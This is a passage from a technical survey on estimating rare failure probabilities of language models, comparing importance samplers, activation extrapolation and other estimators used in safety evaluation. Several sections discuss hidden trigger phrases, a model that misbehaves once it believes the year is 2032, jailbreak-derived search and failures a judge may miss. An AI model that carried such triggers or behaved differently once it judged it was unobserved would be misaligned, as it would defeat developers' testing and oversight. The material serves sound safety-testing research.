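Suppose the score follows a standard normal distribution under P and the model fails when the score exceeds 4.75, so that p = 10⁻⁶. Tilting by θ moves the average score to θ, so at θ = 4.75 half the draws from the tilted distribution are failures. Estimating the normaliser at that tilt from P would take more draws than an ordinary budget allows. The tilted distribution's divergence from P is 11.3 nats, which suggests that about 80,000 draws are needed, but the log weight has a standard deviation of 4.75 nats, so the requirement could be far higher.

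With five equal steps, neighbouring distributions are 0.45 nats apart and the log weight varies by 0.95. About 1,300 independent draws at each of the six tilts, or 7,600 in total, are enough to estimate p with a standard error of 10%, whereas plain sampling would need 100 million draws.

Real samplers produce correlated draws, so this is not enough. Wu and Hilton apply tilted sampling to prompts, while Dorman and colleagues apply it to completions of a fixed prompt and solve for all the normalisers together instead of multiplying ratios.

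A good score is essential. Beh and colleagues study a case like the normal example, in any number of dimensions, with failures on the far side of a flat boundary. Their proposal is the normal distribution that best matches the failing outcomes. The estimate's relative error goes to zero as the number of draws grows, however slowly that number grows compared with 1/p. In practice nobody knows the mean and variance of the failing outcomes in advance, so adaptive methods estimate them from preliminary samples. If the estimated direction doesn't approach the true one as failures become rarer, the divergence between the failing outcomes and the proposal grows without limit.

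Even the ideal normal proposal is very narrow in the direction of the boundary, so a few draws can have enormous weights. Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain sampling may converge faster than importance sampling once there are enough draws for it to work.

A proposal can also produce many failures and still give a wrong estimate. Suppose half the base probability of failure comes from harmful requests that the score detects, and the other half from a trigger phrase that looks innocent until its last word is in place. Samples from the tilted distributions will include many failures of the first kind and almost none of the second. The developer sees hundreds of failures and reports 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true probability, with a small standard error. Beh and colleagues prove that the estimate converges only if the expected number of hits grows without bound, but that this isn't always sufficient.

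A common safeguard is to take half the draws from P and half from the tilted distribution, and to weight every draw by P divided by the mixture, so that no weight can exceed 2. But if the tilted half never reaches the trigger phrase, only the plain half can find it, and n draws without finding it rule out only a probability above about 6/n. With 10,000 draws, this limit is 6 × 10⁻⁴, and the bound at a radius of 0.1 is 0.033, slightly worse than the 0.028 from plain sampling. Tilted sampling can bring the estimate down to 0.012, but the developer can rely on that figure only with some reason to believe that the score steers sampling toward every way the model fails.

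## Rare outputs over random prompts

Wu and Hilton tried score-guided sampling on language models small enough that they could check the answers. They used one-, two- and four-layer transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots. A transformer reads a prompt and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. At temperature zero, it outputs the token with the highest logit. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, Wu and Hilton chose a token, such as "tree" in Hilton's talk, and asked how often the model would output it.

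The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, each drawing every token independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another jumbled Python code ending in a colon, and another "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. Each combination of model and distribution had 256 target tokens, chosen at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. These probabilities were measured by running 2³² prompts (about 4.3 billion) through each model. The estimation methods were limited to the compute of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, plain sampling has a 0.65% chance of producing a target token of probability 10⁻⁷ at least once.

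*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's informal account of the work, acknowledges that the event is unrealistic. A developer could block a dangerous token with a filter, whereas the behaviours people worry about probably involve long chains of generated text or interaction with the outside world.

### The logit as a graded loss

Wu and Hilton's two importance samplers both start from a proposal of the form

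R(x) proportional to P(x) × exp( score(x)/T )

where the score measures how strongly prompt x favours the target token and T is a temperature. (This temperature belongs to the sampler. The model itself still runs at temperature zero.) In a footnote, Wu and Hilton obtain this proposal from a maximisation. Of all distributions R, it is the one that maximises

E_R[score] − T × KL(R||P)

Dividing by T gives θ × E_R[score] − KL(R||P) with θ = 1/T, the expression in the Gibbs variational formula. So the proposal is the dual's tilted distribution, with the score as the loss and the temperature as λ, the weight on the KL divergence. Lowering T has the same effect as enlarging the KL ball.

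The proposal is the worst case for the average score, but not for the event. The worst case for a yes-or-no event makes every failing prompt more likely by the same factor. Hilton described a similar ideal proposal, which upweights all the positive samples uniformly and downweights the rest. Tilting by the logit instead favours some failing prompts over others. If one has a target logit of 20 and another has 16, then at T = 1 the tilt multiplies the first prompt's probability by a factor exp(4), or about 55, times larger than the second's. Each hit on the second prompt must therefore be weighted about 55 times as heavily as a hit on the first. Hilton warned about proposals that concentrate on a tiny subset of the failures, because the huge weights on the rest increase the variance.

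A high target logit also doesn't guarantee a hit, since another token's logit may be higher. The target logit only guides the sampling.

### Two ways to sample from the tilt

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent and adjusts their probabilities separately at each position. The gradient of the target's logit gives a linear estimate of how much replacing the token at a given position would change that logit. ITGIS averages these gradients over prompts drawn from the proposal to get a score for each token at each position. It then multiplies the token's base probability by exp(score/T). The scores and the proposal depend on each other, so the method has to refine them together.

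For example, suppose a token has a 1% chance of appearing at some position, its score is 2 higher than every alternative's, and T is 0.5. The tilt multiplies the token's odds by exp(4), which raises its probability to about 36%. The importance weight is easy to compute because it is the product, over all positions, of the token's old probability divided by its new one.

ITGIS fails when the model responds to combinations of tokens. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens match. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely tokens at each position. On average, no token at either position raises the logit more than any other, so all tokens get equal scores, the proposal stays the same as the base distribution, and matches still occur only once in 1,000 draws.

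Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) uses the target's logit on the whole prompt as the score. The resulting proposal distribution doesn't split into separate token distributions, so MHIS samples from it with a random walk, using Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, the walk picks a random position and proposes a replacement token, using the gradient there to favour tokens that should raise the target's logit. Wu and Hilton adapted this gradient step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for constructing jailbreaks. If the last token is "cat", the gradient at the position before it may favour "cat" too, so the walk can find a matching pair that ITGIS would produce only by chance.

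The weights require the normaliser Z, which the walk doesn't directly provide. But the average of P/R under R is 1, so 1/Z equals the average of exp(−score/T) along the walk. Estimating Z this way limits how strong the tilt can be. In the earlier normal example, where a model fails if a standard normal score exceeds 4.75, tilting by 4.75 makes half the draws failures, but the average that determines Z then depends on prompts with ordinary scores, which the walk would visit about once in a million steps. Tilting by 2 makes only about 0.3% of draws failures, yet 65,536 independent draws would be enough to estimate p to within about 10%. A real walk would need more because its draws are correlated.

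### Extrapolating from activations

Unlike the two samplers, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't have to find prompts that produce the target. It runs ordinary prompts through the model, fits a distribution to the model's activations, and uses that distribution to estimate the rare probability. Wu and Hilton call this approach activation extrapolation.

QLD works on the activation vector just before the model converts it into logits. It collects these vectors from n ordinary prompts and "whitens" them, which means changing coordinates so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then splits each whitened vector into a part a along one fixed direction and a part b containing everything else. It treats the two parts as independent and combines every a with every b, which makes n² synthetic activations from the n real ones. The estimate is the fraction of these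 synthetic activations for which the target has the highest logit. The full 65,536 samples would give 4.3 billion pairs, as many as there were samples in the ground-truth run.

Checking the pairs one by one would take too long, but a can vary only along a line. For a given b, the target's logit therefore exceeds every other logit when a set of linear inequalities in one number holds, and the values of a that satisfy them form an interval. Once the a's are sorted, we can quickly count how many fall in the interval, so the whole calculation takes time roughly proportional to n.

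QLD takes the direction for a from the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target. Wu and Hilton wanted a and b to contribute about equally. Suppose the target requires two unrelated things, each with a probability of 1 in 30,000. They occur together in about one in a billion prompts, but a sample of 65,536 should contain each about twice, and QLD combines them.

This works only if the two parts are independent, but whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. If large values of a and b tend to occur in different prompts, QLD creates combinations that the model never produces, and the estimate is too high. If they tend to occur together, the estimate is too low. More samples reduce the random error but not this bias.

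Hilton said the method began as an attempt to fit a normal distribution to the logits. The fit described the tails badly, and most of the benefit came from splitting the activations in two. Wu and Hilton kept a cruder version as a baseline, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

### The 2024 ranking

In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both importance samplers beat QLD, and QLD beat the normal fit. The normal fit was hardly better than guessing the best constant. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. The Center suggests that larger models are harder to approximate with linear functions and respond more to interactions between tokens. Results varied considerably across the eight prompt distributions.

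This is a result from 2024 about models with at most four layers, and it also depends on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. They used the Itakura–Saito loss:

truth/estimate − log( truth/estimate ) − 1

An estimate 100 times too high has a loss of 3.6, one 100 times too low has a loss of 94, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Because the methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton transformed each estimate x to a × x^c + b before scoring it, choosing the three constants to minimise the loss on other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. The constant b makes every zero estimate positive. A developer estimating the probability of a real rare failure doesn't have known probabilities from which to choose b.

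### The comparison without calibration

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same models, distributions and range of probabilities, but scored the raw estimates. ITGIS and MHIS frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD returned positive estimates that were usually too high, and the excess was largest for the rarest tokens.

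Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code. A numerical tolerance should have allowed tiny violations of an inequality, but it had the wrong sign, so the program rejected acceptable points near the boundary. The corrected QLD does better than it did in 2024.

They added a method of their own, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, or GA-AMLS. It works with the same kind of internal activations as QLD, and its score is the target's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero. The method starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary prompts and proceeds in levels:

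- It sets a threshold that about 40% of the points meet and discards the rest.
- It copies the survivors until there are 2,000 points again.
- It moves the copies around by Markov chain Monte Carlo, rejecting any move that takes a point below the threshold.

The method repeats these steps with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, then multiplies the surviving fractions together. If a fraction of 0.4 survives each level, a one-in-a-million event takes about 15 levels, since 0.4¹⁵ is about 10⁻⁶.

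In Parulekar and Liu's method, the random moves follow a fitted distribution in which every whitened coordinate is independent and has heavier tails than a normal distribution. The method therefore estimates the probability of the event under this distribution, and a point it reaches might not correspond to any prompt.

To score estimates of zero, Parulekar and Liu designed a family of losses that stay finite there. A parameter α controls how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate by the same factor. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are about the same, and a 100-fold error in either direction scores about 16. At α = 2 the loss is almost the Itakura–Saito loss, except that the penalty at zero is finite. The table shows average losses over the eight distributions, where lower is better.

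| Model | Penalty | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | equal | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | equal | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | equal | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | underestimates cost more | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | underestimates cost more | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,020 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | underestimates cost more | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,550 |

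When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS scores better than QLD on two of the models and roughly the same on the third. When underestimates are penalized more than overestimates, QLD scores better on all three. The Python prompts on the one-layer model show why. With equal penalties, QLD scores 58 and GA-AMLS 6.2, equivalent to uniform errors of about 960-fold and 24-fold. With unequal penalties, the same estimates score 5.3 and 11.4, because QLD's huge errors were nearly all overestimates, which are penalized lightly, while some of GA-AMLS's errors were underestimates.

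QLD doesn't always overestimate, though. For hexadecimal prompts on the two-layer model, its average loss is about 14,600 when the loss function penalizes underestimates more heavily. Overestimates alone couldn't produce a loss that large, so some of its estimates must have been far too low.

### Bias, spread and known answers

GA-AMLS is less biased than QLD, but its errors vary more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu measured the standard deviation of the log₁₀ error in ten combinations of model and distribution. Their sample included some tokens chosen for their large underestimates. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 for GA-AMLS and from 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. A standard deviation of 0.7 corresponds to a factor of five, and 3.1 to a factor of more than 1,000.

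Repeating the calculation for the same token gave almost the same estimate, with a typical standard deviation of at most 0.1 for GA-AMLS. A developer who gets similar estimates from five runs therefore learns very little about whether they are right.

The worst underestimates seem to come from the choice of fitted distribution, not from poor mixing of the random walk. Parulekar and Liu tested several fits with the two-layer model, using 12 tokens per prompt distribution, and counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. On hexadecimal prompts, 92% were that low with a normal distribution, 8% with their default heavy-tailed distribution and none with an even heavier tail. The choice made much less difference on Python and English prompts. Letting the coordinates share a common tail, so that they tend to be extreme together, also removed the remaining failure on hexadecimal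 prompts. But these are single runs on a few tokens, and a developer who didn't know the true probabilities wouldn't know which tail to choose.

The reference probabilities are also noisy. At p = 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion prompts produce about four hits, for a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the tokens with the fewest hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model under equal penalties. For tokens with at least 2,000 hits (a probability above roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷), QLD scored better on the two-layer and four-layer models. GA-AMLS kept its advantage for rarer tokens, including those with 50 to 200 hits, where the reference is accurate to within about 14%.

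It also uses much more computation. On the two-layer model, one estimate took about 400 seconds, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. It used about 40 times as many floating-point operations as MHIS. The comparison doesn't show how well the importance samplers would do with the extra computation, or how stronger samplers would do. The Alignment Research Center says Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, but didn't implement it because it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

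The two rankings differ partly because they measure different things. Wu and Hilton's fit removes an estimator's typical bias and replaces its zeros, so their ranking mostly reflects how well the estimates track the true probabilities after being corrected with known answers. The importance samplers did best on this measure. Parulekar and Liu measure the error in the uncorrected estimates, where the importance samplers come last because of their zeros. ITGIS still beats MHIS on the one-layer model and loses to it on the four-layer model, as it did in 2024.

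A developer who, like Parulekar and Liu, doesn't know the true probabilities of rare tokens could compromise by choosing the correction on tokens common enough to measure directly and hoping that it carries over to rarer ones. Parulekar and Liu tuned GA-AMLS this way, using tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Neither paper tests whether a correction chosen on such tokens would still work at a probability of 10⁻⁹.

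### Three errors, passed through the bound

The effect of these errors depends on which bound uses the estimate. Suppose the true p is 10⁻⁶. The table shows the worst-case probability a developer would report after a zero estimate, an estimate 100 times too low and an estimate 100 times too high. It uses radii and a likelihood-ratio cap from earlier.

| Estimate of p | KL, ρ = 0.1 | KL, ρ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Ratio capped at 2.6 |
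|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (correct) | 0.012 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0079 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.023 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

At the larger KL radius, a 100-fold underestimate lowers the bound by a third, and a 100-fold overestimate roughly doubles it. Only an estimate of zero ruins the bound, so a developer using it needs just a rough positive estimate, which the 95% limit from plain sampling provides.

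At the smaller KL radius, the overestimate makes the bound 16 times too high, while the underestimate makes it about 3 times too low. Under the cap, the bound is off by the same factor as the estimate in both cases.

The overestimate loosens the bound but leaves it true. The underestimate makes the capped bound false, and nothing in the output would show this, whereas a zero is at least recognisable as a failure to find anything. QLD's tendency to overestimate is therefore useful for a capped bound, but the bound still isn't guaranteed to hold, because some of QLD's estimates are too low.

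### When no search can find the failure

Every importance sampler has to find at least one failing prompt, which is practically impossible for some models. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input into a fixed-length string of bits. The hash is quick to compute, but nobody knows how to reverse it.

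Suppose a model computes a hash of its prompt, and the catastrophe is a hash that begins with 30 zero bits. Changing one token scrambles the whole hash, so a prompt whose hash begins with 29 zeros is no closer to failing than any other. A score therefore can't guide the sampler toward failures, and finding one takes about a billion attempts. But anyone who knows that the model computes a hash can treat its bits as fair coin flips and calculate the failure probability, 2⁻³⁰ or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, without finding a failure.

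If the target is a particular 256-bit hash, the same reasoning gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, about 10⁻⁷⁷, and no user could find a matching input by searching. The worst-case probability over a KL ball of radius 0.1 is still about 1 in 1,700, because the ball includes distributions that put more weight on matching inputs. Someone who planted the trigger and already knew a matching input could send it every day.

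Hilton's talk gives a less artificial case, in which a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but an intelligent model may notice that the other details don't fit. Hilton suggests that the testers randomise whatever they are unsure of, such as the president's name, so that a few of the resulting documents might be convincing. A method that examines the model's internals might then identify three neurons that each check one detail, and predict that the model would misbehave if all three fired together, even without a document that sets off all three.

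If each of the three neurons fires on one document in 1,000, treating them as independent gives a probability of 10⁻⁹ that all three fire. That might be accurate for the randomised documents, but in 2032 ordinary newspapers would get all the details right at once. The estimate would still be useful, because the developer would learn that the bad behaviour is possible and have something to train against.

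### Estimates without samples

QLD still runs tens of thousands of prompts and uses only the last step of the model's computation. Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) run no prompts in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (The Wu of Wu and Hilton is Gabriel Wu.) They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed nonlinear function to each number. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs follow a normal distribution.

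Their algorithm uses a given network's weights to work out how the input distribution changes from layer to layer. It describes each layer's distribution by its cumulants. The first two orders are means and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution, starting with skewness. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants according to an exact formula. For nonlinear functions, the algorithm uses a polynomial expansion, keeping only terms up to a chosen order.

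The higher orders are especially important in the tails. A standard normal variable exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. A skewness of 0.1 raises this to about 0.0019, by the usual first-order correction.

For the rare-event test, Wu and colleagues replaced the last nonlinear function with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the expected output is a probability. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units, and the algorithm kept cumulants up to the third order. Plain sampling could draw N = 5,695 samples with the same amount of computation. For probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, the algorithm's relative error was under 30%, while the error from plain sampling would be about 1,000%, which is worse than always guessing zero. The algorithm remained more accurate than every other method they tried until the probability was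 nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the work, the advantage over sampling is greater in the tails than in the body of the distribution.

Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm for estimating average outputs needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, if the depth is fixed, the nonlinear functions are polynomials and the required accuracy is high enough. The advantage shrinks as depth increases. At a width of 256, the algorithms beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four, but with eight, the versions that track fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

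Parulekar and Liu describe this work as complementary to theirs because it deals with random networks and a mathematically simple input distribution, while they study trained language models. Training gives the weights structure that the algorithm doesn't take into account. Wu and colleagues expect that extending the approach to trained networks would require a record of how training selected the weights. They list handling inputs known only through samples, such as real user prompts, as another open problem. The 30% figure is an average error over many random networks, so it doesn't give a confidence limit for any one of them.

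## Rare completions of a fixed prompt

Wu and Hilton's models always give the same answer to the same prompt, so a rare output has to come from a rare prompt. Chatbots normally sample their replies, so a single prompt can also lead to a rare bad outcome.

With the prompt fixed, P is the model's distribution over completions, which makes the importance weights easy to compute. The hard part is drawing completions that often fall in A and, within A, occur in roughly the same proportions as under P.

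### Cutting and regenerating

Dorman and colleagues, who are physicists at the University of Nottingham, adapted a sampler that chemists use to study rare molecular events. They choose a numerical property of the completion, such as how hard it is to read, and sample from P tilted by that property. They write the tilt as exp(−λφ), where φ is the property, so their λ corresponds to a tilt strength of θ = −λ. (It isn't the dual's multiplier λ, which is 1/θ.)

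The sampler starts from an ordinary completion and repeats three steps:

- It cuts the completion at a random position and keeps the text before the cut.
- It has the original model write a new ending.
- It accepts the new version with probability exp(θ × change in φ), or with certainty if that number is above 1, and otherwise keeps the old version.

For example, if θ is 0.5 and the new ending lowers the score from 9 to 5, the sampler accepts it with probability exp(−2), or about 14%.

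The model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule. Under the tilted distribution, the probability ratio of the new completion to the old one is the ratio of their base probabilities times exp(θ × change in φ), but the model already proposes endings in proportion to their base probabilities. The method therefore doesn't need the model's weights, only the ability to have it continue a partial reply.

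The sampler's main weakness is that it rarely changes the start of a completion. In a 100-token completion, only about one cut in ten changes the tenth token. Such a cut also discards nearly everything that made the score high, so the sampler will probably reject the result. This could seriously limit its use in safety testing if a model's opening words determine whether it refuses.

As with prompts, a yes-or-no result can't guide the sampler, so Dorman and colleagues suggest tilting by a proxy, such as a count of words that tend to appear in unsafe replies.

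### Combining the tilts

Dorman and colleagues run the sampler at a series of tilts, each starting from the last text of the one before, and then pool all the draws. They treat the pool as one sample from a mixture of the tilted distributions. If a share α_j of the draws came from tilt θ_j, the weight of a completion x is

w(x) = 1 / ( the sum over j of α_j × exp(θ_j φ(x)) / Z(θ_j) )

The weights contain the unknown normalisers, but each normaliser is the average of exp(θ_j φ) under P, so the same weighted draws can estimate it. K tilts give K equations in K unknowns, which a computer solves together. Chemists call this method the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. It uses every draw to estimate every normaliser, provided that the scores from neighbouring tilts overlap.

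The logarithms of these normalisers are points on the curve log Z(θ) in the dual. This connection is an inference, since Dorman and colleagues don't calculate a robust bound. A developer with accurate normalisers could compute (ρ + log Z(θ))/θ at each positive tilt and take the smallest value as an upper bound on the worst-case average score. Completions sampled at the tilt where the divergence reaches ρ come from the worst-case distribution, so the developer could also read those.

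### Unreadable children's stories

Dorman and colleagues tested TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on simple children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. They measured reading difficulty with the automated readability index, which rises with the number of characters per word and words per sentence. A score of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six and a score of 14 to a university student. They capped the index at 15, partly because extreme scores made the sampler get stuck. They also studied the log-probability of the completion.

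The prompt was the opening of a story about a rhinoceros, and each completion was 100 tokens long. For each property, the experiment compared two ways to use about 400 million tokens. Plain sampling produced 4.2 million completions. The tilted sampler used ten tilts in each direction, with 400,000 steps at each, and produced about 8 million completions because an average step regenerates only half the text. The analysis discarded the first tenth of each run, along with every tilt at which parallel runs differed too much, and added 200,000 plain samples.

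Plain sampling found readability scores only within the range of the training stories. The tilted estimates extended well beyond it, to densities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could detect. Another comparison on four starting prompts gave similar results, except that plain sampling reached further into the easy-to-read tail for one of them.

The error bars are 96% confidence intervals. Completions within a run resemble one another, so Dorman and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole runs 100 times and recalculating the histogram each time. In the tails, the intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates than those from plain sampling. Resampling can't detect an error that all the runs share, such as stopping too early, so they also compared the full results with those from the first half of each run. Some tail estimates changed by nearly their full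 value, and the changes ranged from slightly smaller than the error bars to about the same size. They concluded that the tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, and that longer runs would help more than additional runs. An error of that size would hardly affect a KL bound at a radius of 0.1, but it would change a bound based on a capped ratio by the same factor as the estimate.

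Many of the least readable completions repeated one syllable dozens of times, which the readability index counts as a very long word. No story in the training data looks like this, yet the model gave the text a high probability. Tilting favors whatever raises the score most easily, which may not be what the developer intended.

Dorman and colleagues could check their estimates only against plain sampling, which gives about four hits at a probability of 10⁻⁶ and almost none below that. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested the cut-and-regenerate sampler on events whose probabilities they had verified independently. It had no hits on events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to its small local changes, which make isolated clusters of failures hard to reach. They were promoting a competing method, but the result is consistent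 with the weakness at the start of the text.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

Angell and colleagues sample complete, independent replies instead of using the random walk. The replies come from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, and importance weights correct for the difference. The alteration shifts the model's internal activations by an adjustable amount as it generates each reply.

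A stronger shift produces more failures, but it also makes the copy write less like the original, so the weights vary more. The weight is a product of one probability ratio per token, so its relative variance grows quickly with the length of the reply. If the log of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance of the weight is about 1.2 times the square of its mean for a 20-token reply and about 9 million times for a 400-token reply.

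Angell and colleagues reduce this variation in two ways. They blend the copy's next-token probabilities with the original's, and they switch to the original model after a certain number of tokens, after which the ratio is exactly 1. To choose the settings, they generate trial replies with random settings, reweight them to match the original model's distribution, and pick the settings under which the weighted harmful replies are most probable. They tune on a tenth of the queries and use the chosen settings for all of them.

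They used 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without jailbreaks, and five models with safety training. A separate language model judged whether each reply was harmful. Before estimating anything, they counted the requests that led to at least one reply judged harmful:

| Model | One reply, always taking the likeliest token | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
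| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column partly reflects the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a model that never misbehaved would still have at least one flagged reply on 63% of requests. If the judge's false-alarm rate is the same for every request, Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the rate on that model's replies is below about 2 in 100,000. The same calculation gives looser limits for the other models, from about 3 in 100,000 for Phi-4 to about 5 in 10,000 for Llama-3.2-1B. Importance sampling doesn't remove these mistakes, because it estimates how often the judge flags a reply. A precise estimate of 10⁻⁵ could therefore consist entirely of false alarms. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible, and add that a sufficiently capable misaligned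 model could cause harm that the judge doesn't notice.

### What 10,000 samples can confirm

For each request, Angell and colleagues compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted replies with one from 10,000 plain replies. Most pairs of estimates agreed closely. The researchers estimate that weighting is 10 to 20 times more efficient overall, and say that 500 weighted replies can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. A sample of 500 plain replies would have about a 5% chance of including such an event.

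They also tested two of the models for two milder faults, flattering the user and making things up, using 20 innocuous but leading questions for each fault. The weighted estimates were at least as accurate as plain ones at every sample size, and their advantage was larger when the fault was rarer.

The reference estimates are too noisy to confirm much at low probabilities. A probability of 10⁻³ gives about ten hits in 10,000 replies, and ten hits are consistent with true probabilities from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. At 10⁻⁴, one hit is expected, and 37% of such requests would have none. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no hits, so a request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ would enter the comparison only about one time in ten, with a reference value at least ten times too high.

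There is no independent check on estimates below 10⁻⁴. For one request, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹² on Phi-4 and exactly zero on Qwen2.5-7B. A very low estimate could mean that the model is very safe, or it could mean that the altered copy fails in wordings the original would almost never use, while the sample misses the original's own ways of failing.

The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. The experiments covered only single replies from models that don't reason step by step before answering. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the estimator to reasoning models and longer conversations, but didn't test these extensions.

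### An exact tilt or an easy one

Yang and colleagues split the variance of an importance-sampling estimate in a way that clarifies the choice between the two proposals. Let r be the proportion of the proposal's draws that fail, and let D be the χ² divergence of the original model's failures from the proposal's failures. The variance of one weighted draw, divided by p², is

(1 − r)/r + D/r

The first term is large when failures are scarce, and the second is large when the proposal produces them in the wrong proportions. If half the draws fail, a standard error of 10% takes 100 independent draws when D is zero and about 10,000 when D is 50.

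Under Dorman and colleagues' exact tilt, a completion's weight depends only on its score, so D stays small as long as the failures have similar scores. But the sampler produces correlated draws and may never reach some of the failures. Angell and colleagues' draws are independent and take little more compute than ordinary replies. But the altered copy only resembles a tilt towards harm, so two equally harmful replies can have very different weights, and D could be small or large.

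Yang and colleagues point out that D is hardest to measure when it is largest. The replies that contribute most to D are those the proposal rarely produces, so a batch of draws can have similar weights and still miss most of the base probability of failure.

They also object that Angell and colleagues need examples of the bad behaviour to build and tune the copy. Examples of harmful replies to harmful requests are easy to get, but finding examples of something no model has yet done may amount to the original problem.

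Their own method, iterative unalignment, trains a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. The training signal is a smooth stand-in for the event, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The stand-in can be broader than the event. If the event is that an AI agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, the stand-in might reward any attempt to delete data, since every instance of the event includes one. False positives only waste draws, but if the stand-in leaves out some true cases, the estimate may miss them.

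The tests covered more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ and reference values obtained separately. For events that depend on which tokens appear and have probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2, estimates from 128 draws for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of repeated runs. These results are much stronger evidence about very rare events than either earlier paper provides, but the models are small, and the token events are far easier to define than harm.

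In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically move the sampling budget towards partial replies that seem more likely to end in the event. They don't need to train a copy as a proposal model, but the method still depends on recognising promising partial replies. They report that it is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

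### Extrapolating from blended models

In a forum post, Pernice and Aranguri propose dropping the weights. At each token, they blend the logits of the original model and a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed, with a share α from the original. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1, where the blend is the original model.

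The experiment used one model, Qwen 3 4B, and prompts on which it never complied in 100 attempts. The task was to distinguish prompts on which the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts from those on which it never did. The method ranked the prompts as well as plain sampling that used up to 30 times as many replies.

This result is preliminary. A ranking doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right, since a method whose estimates were all 100 times too low would score just as well. Pernice and Aranguri also report beating importance sampling, but their version of it samples directly from the altered model, without the blending and early switch that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights.

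The straight line is only an empirical pattern, as the paper acknowledges, and extrapolating along it magnifies small errors. Suppose a blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7. On a log scale, the line through those points gives 10⁻⁵ at α = 1, the original model. With 100 replies per blend, 1% is a single compliant reply. Three compliant replies instead of one would raise the forecast to 8 × 10⁻⁴, about 80 times higher. More replies would reduce this noise, but not the error that arises if the curve bends before α = 1.

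### From tested prompts to new ones

All these methods estimate the failure probability of one prompt at a time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such estimates to predict the highest failure probability in a much larger set of prompts than the developer tested. The prediction relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples.

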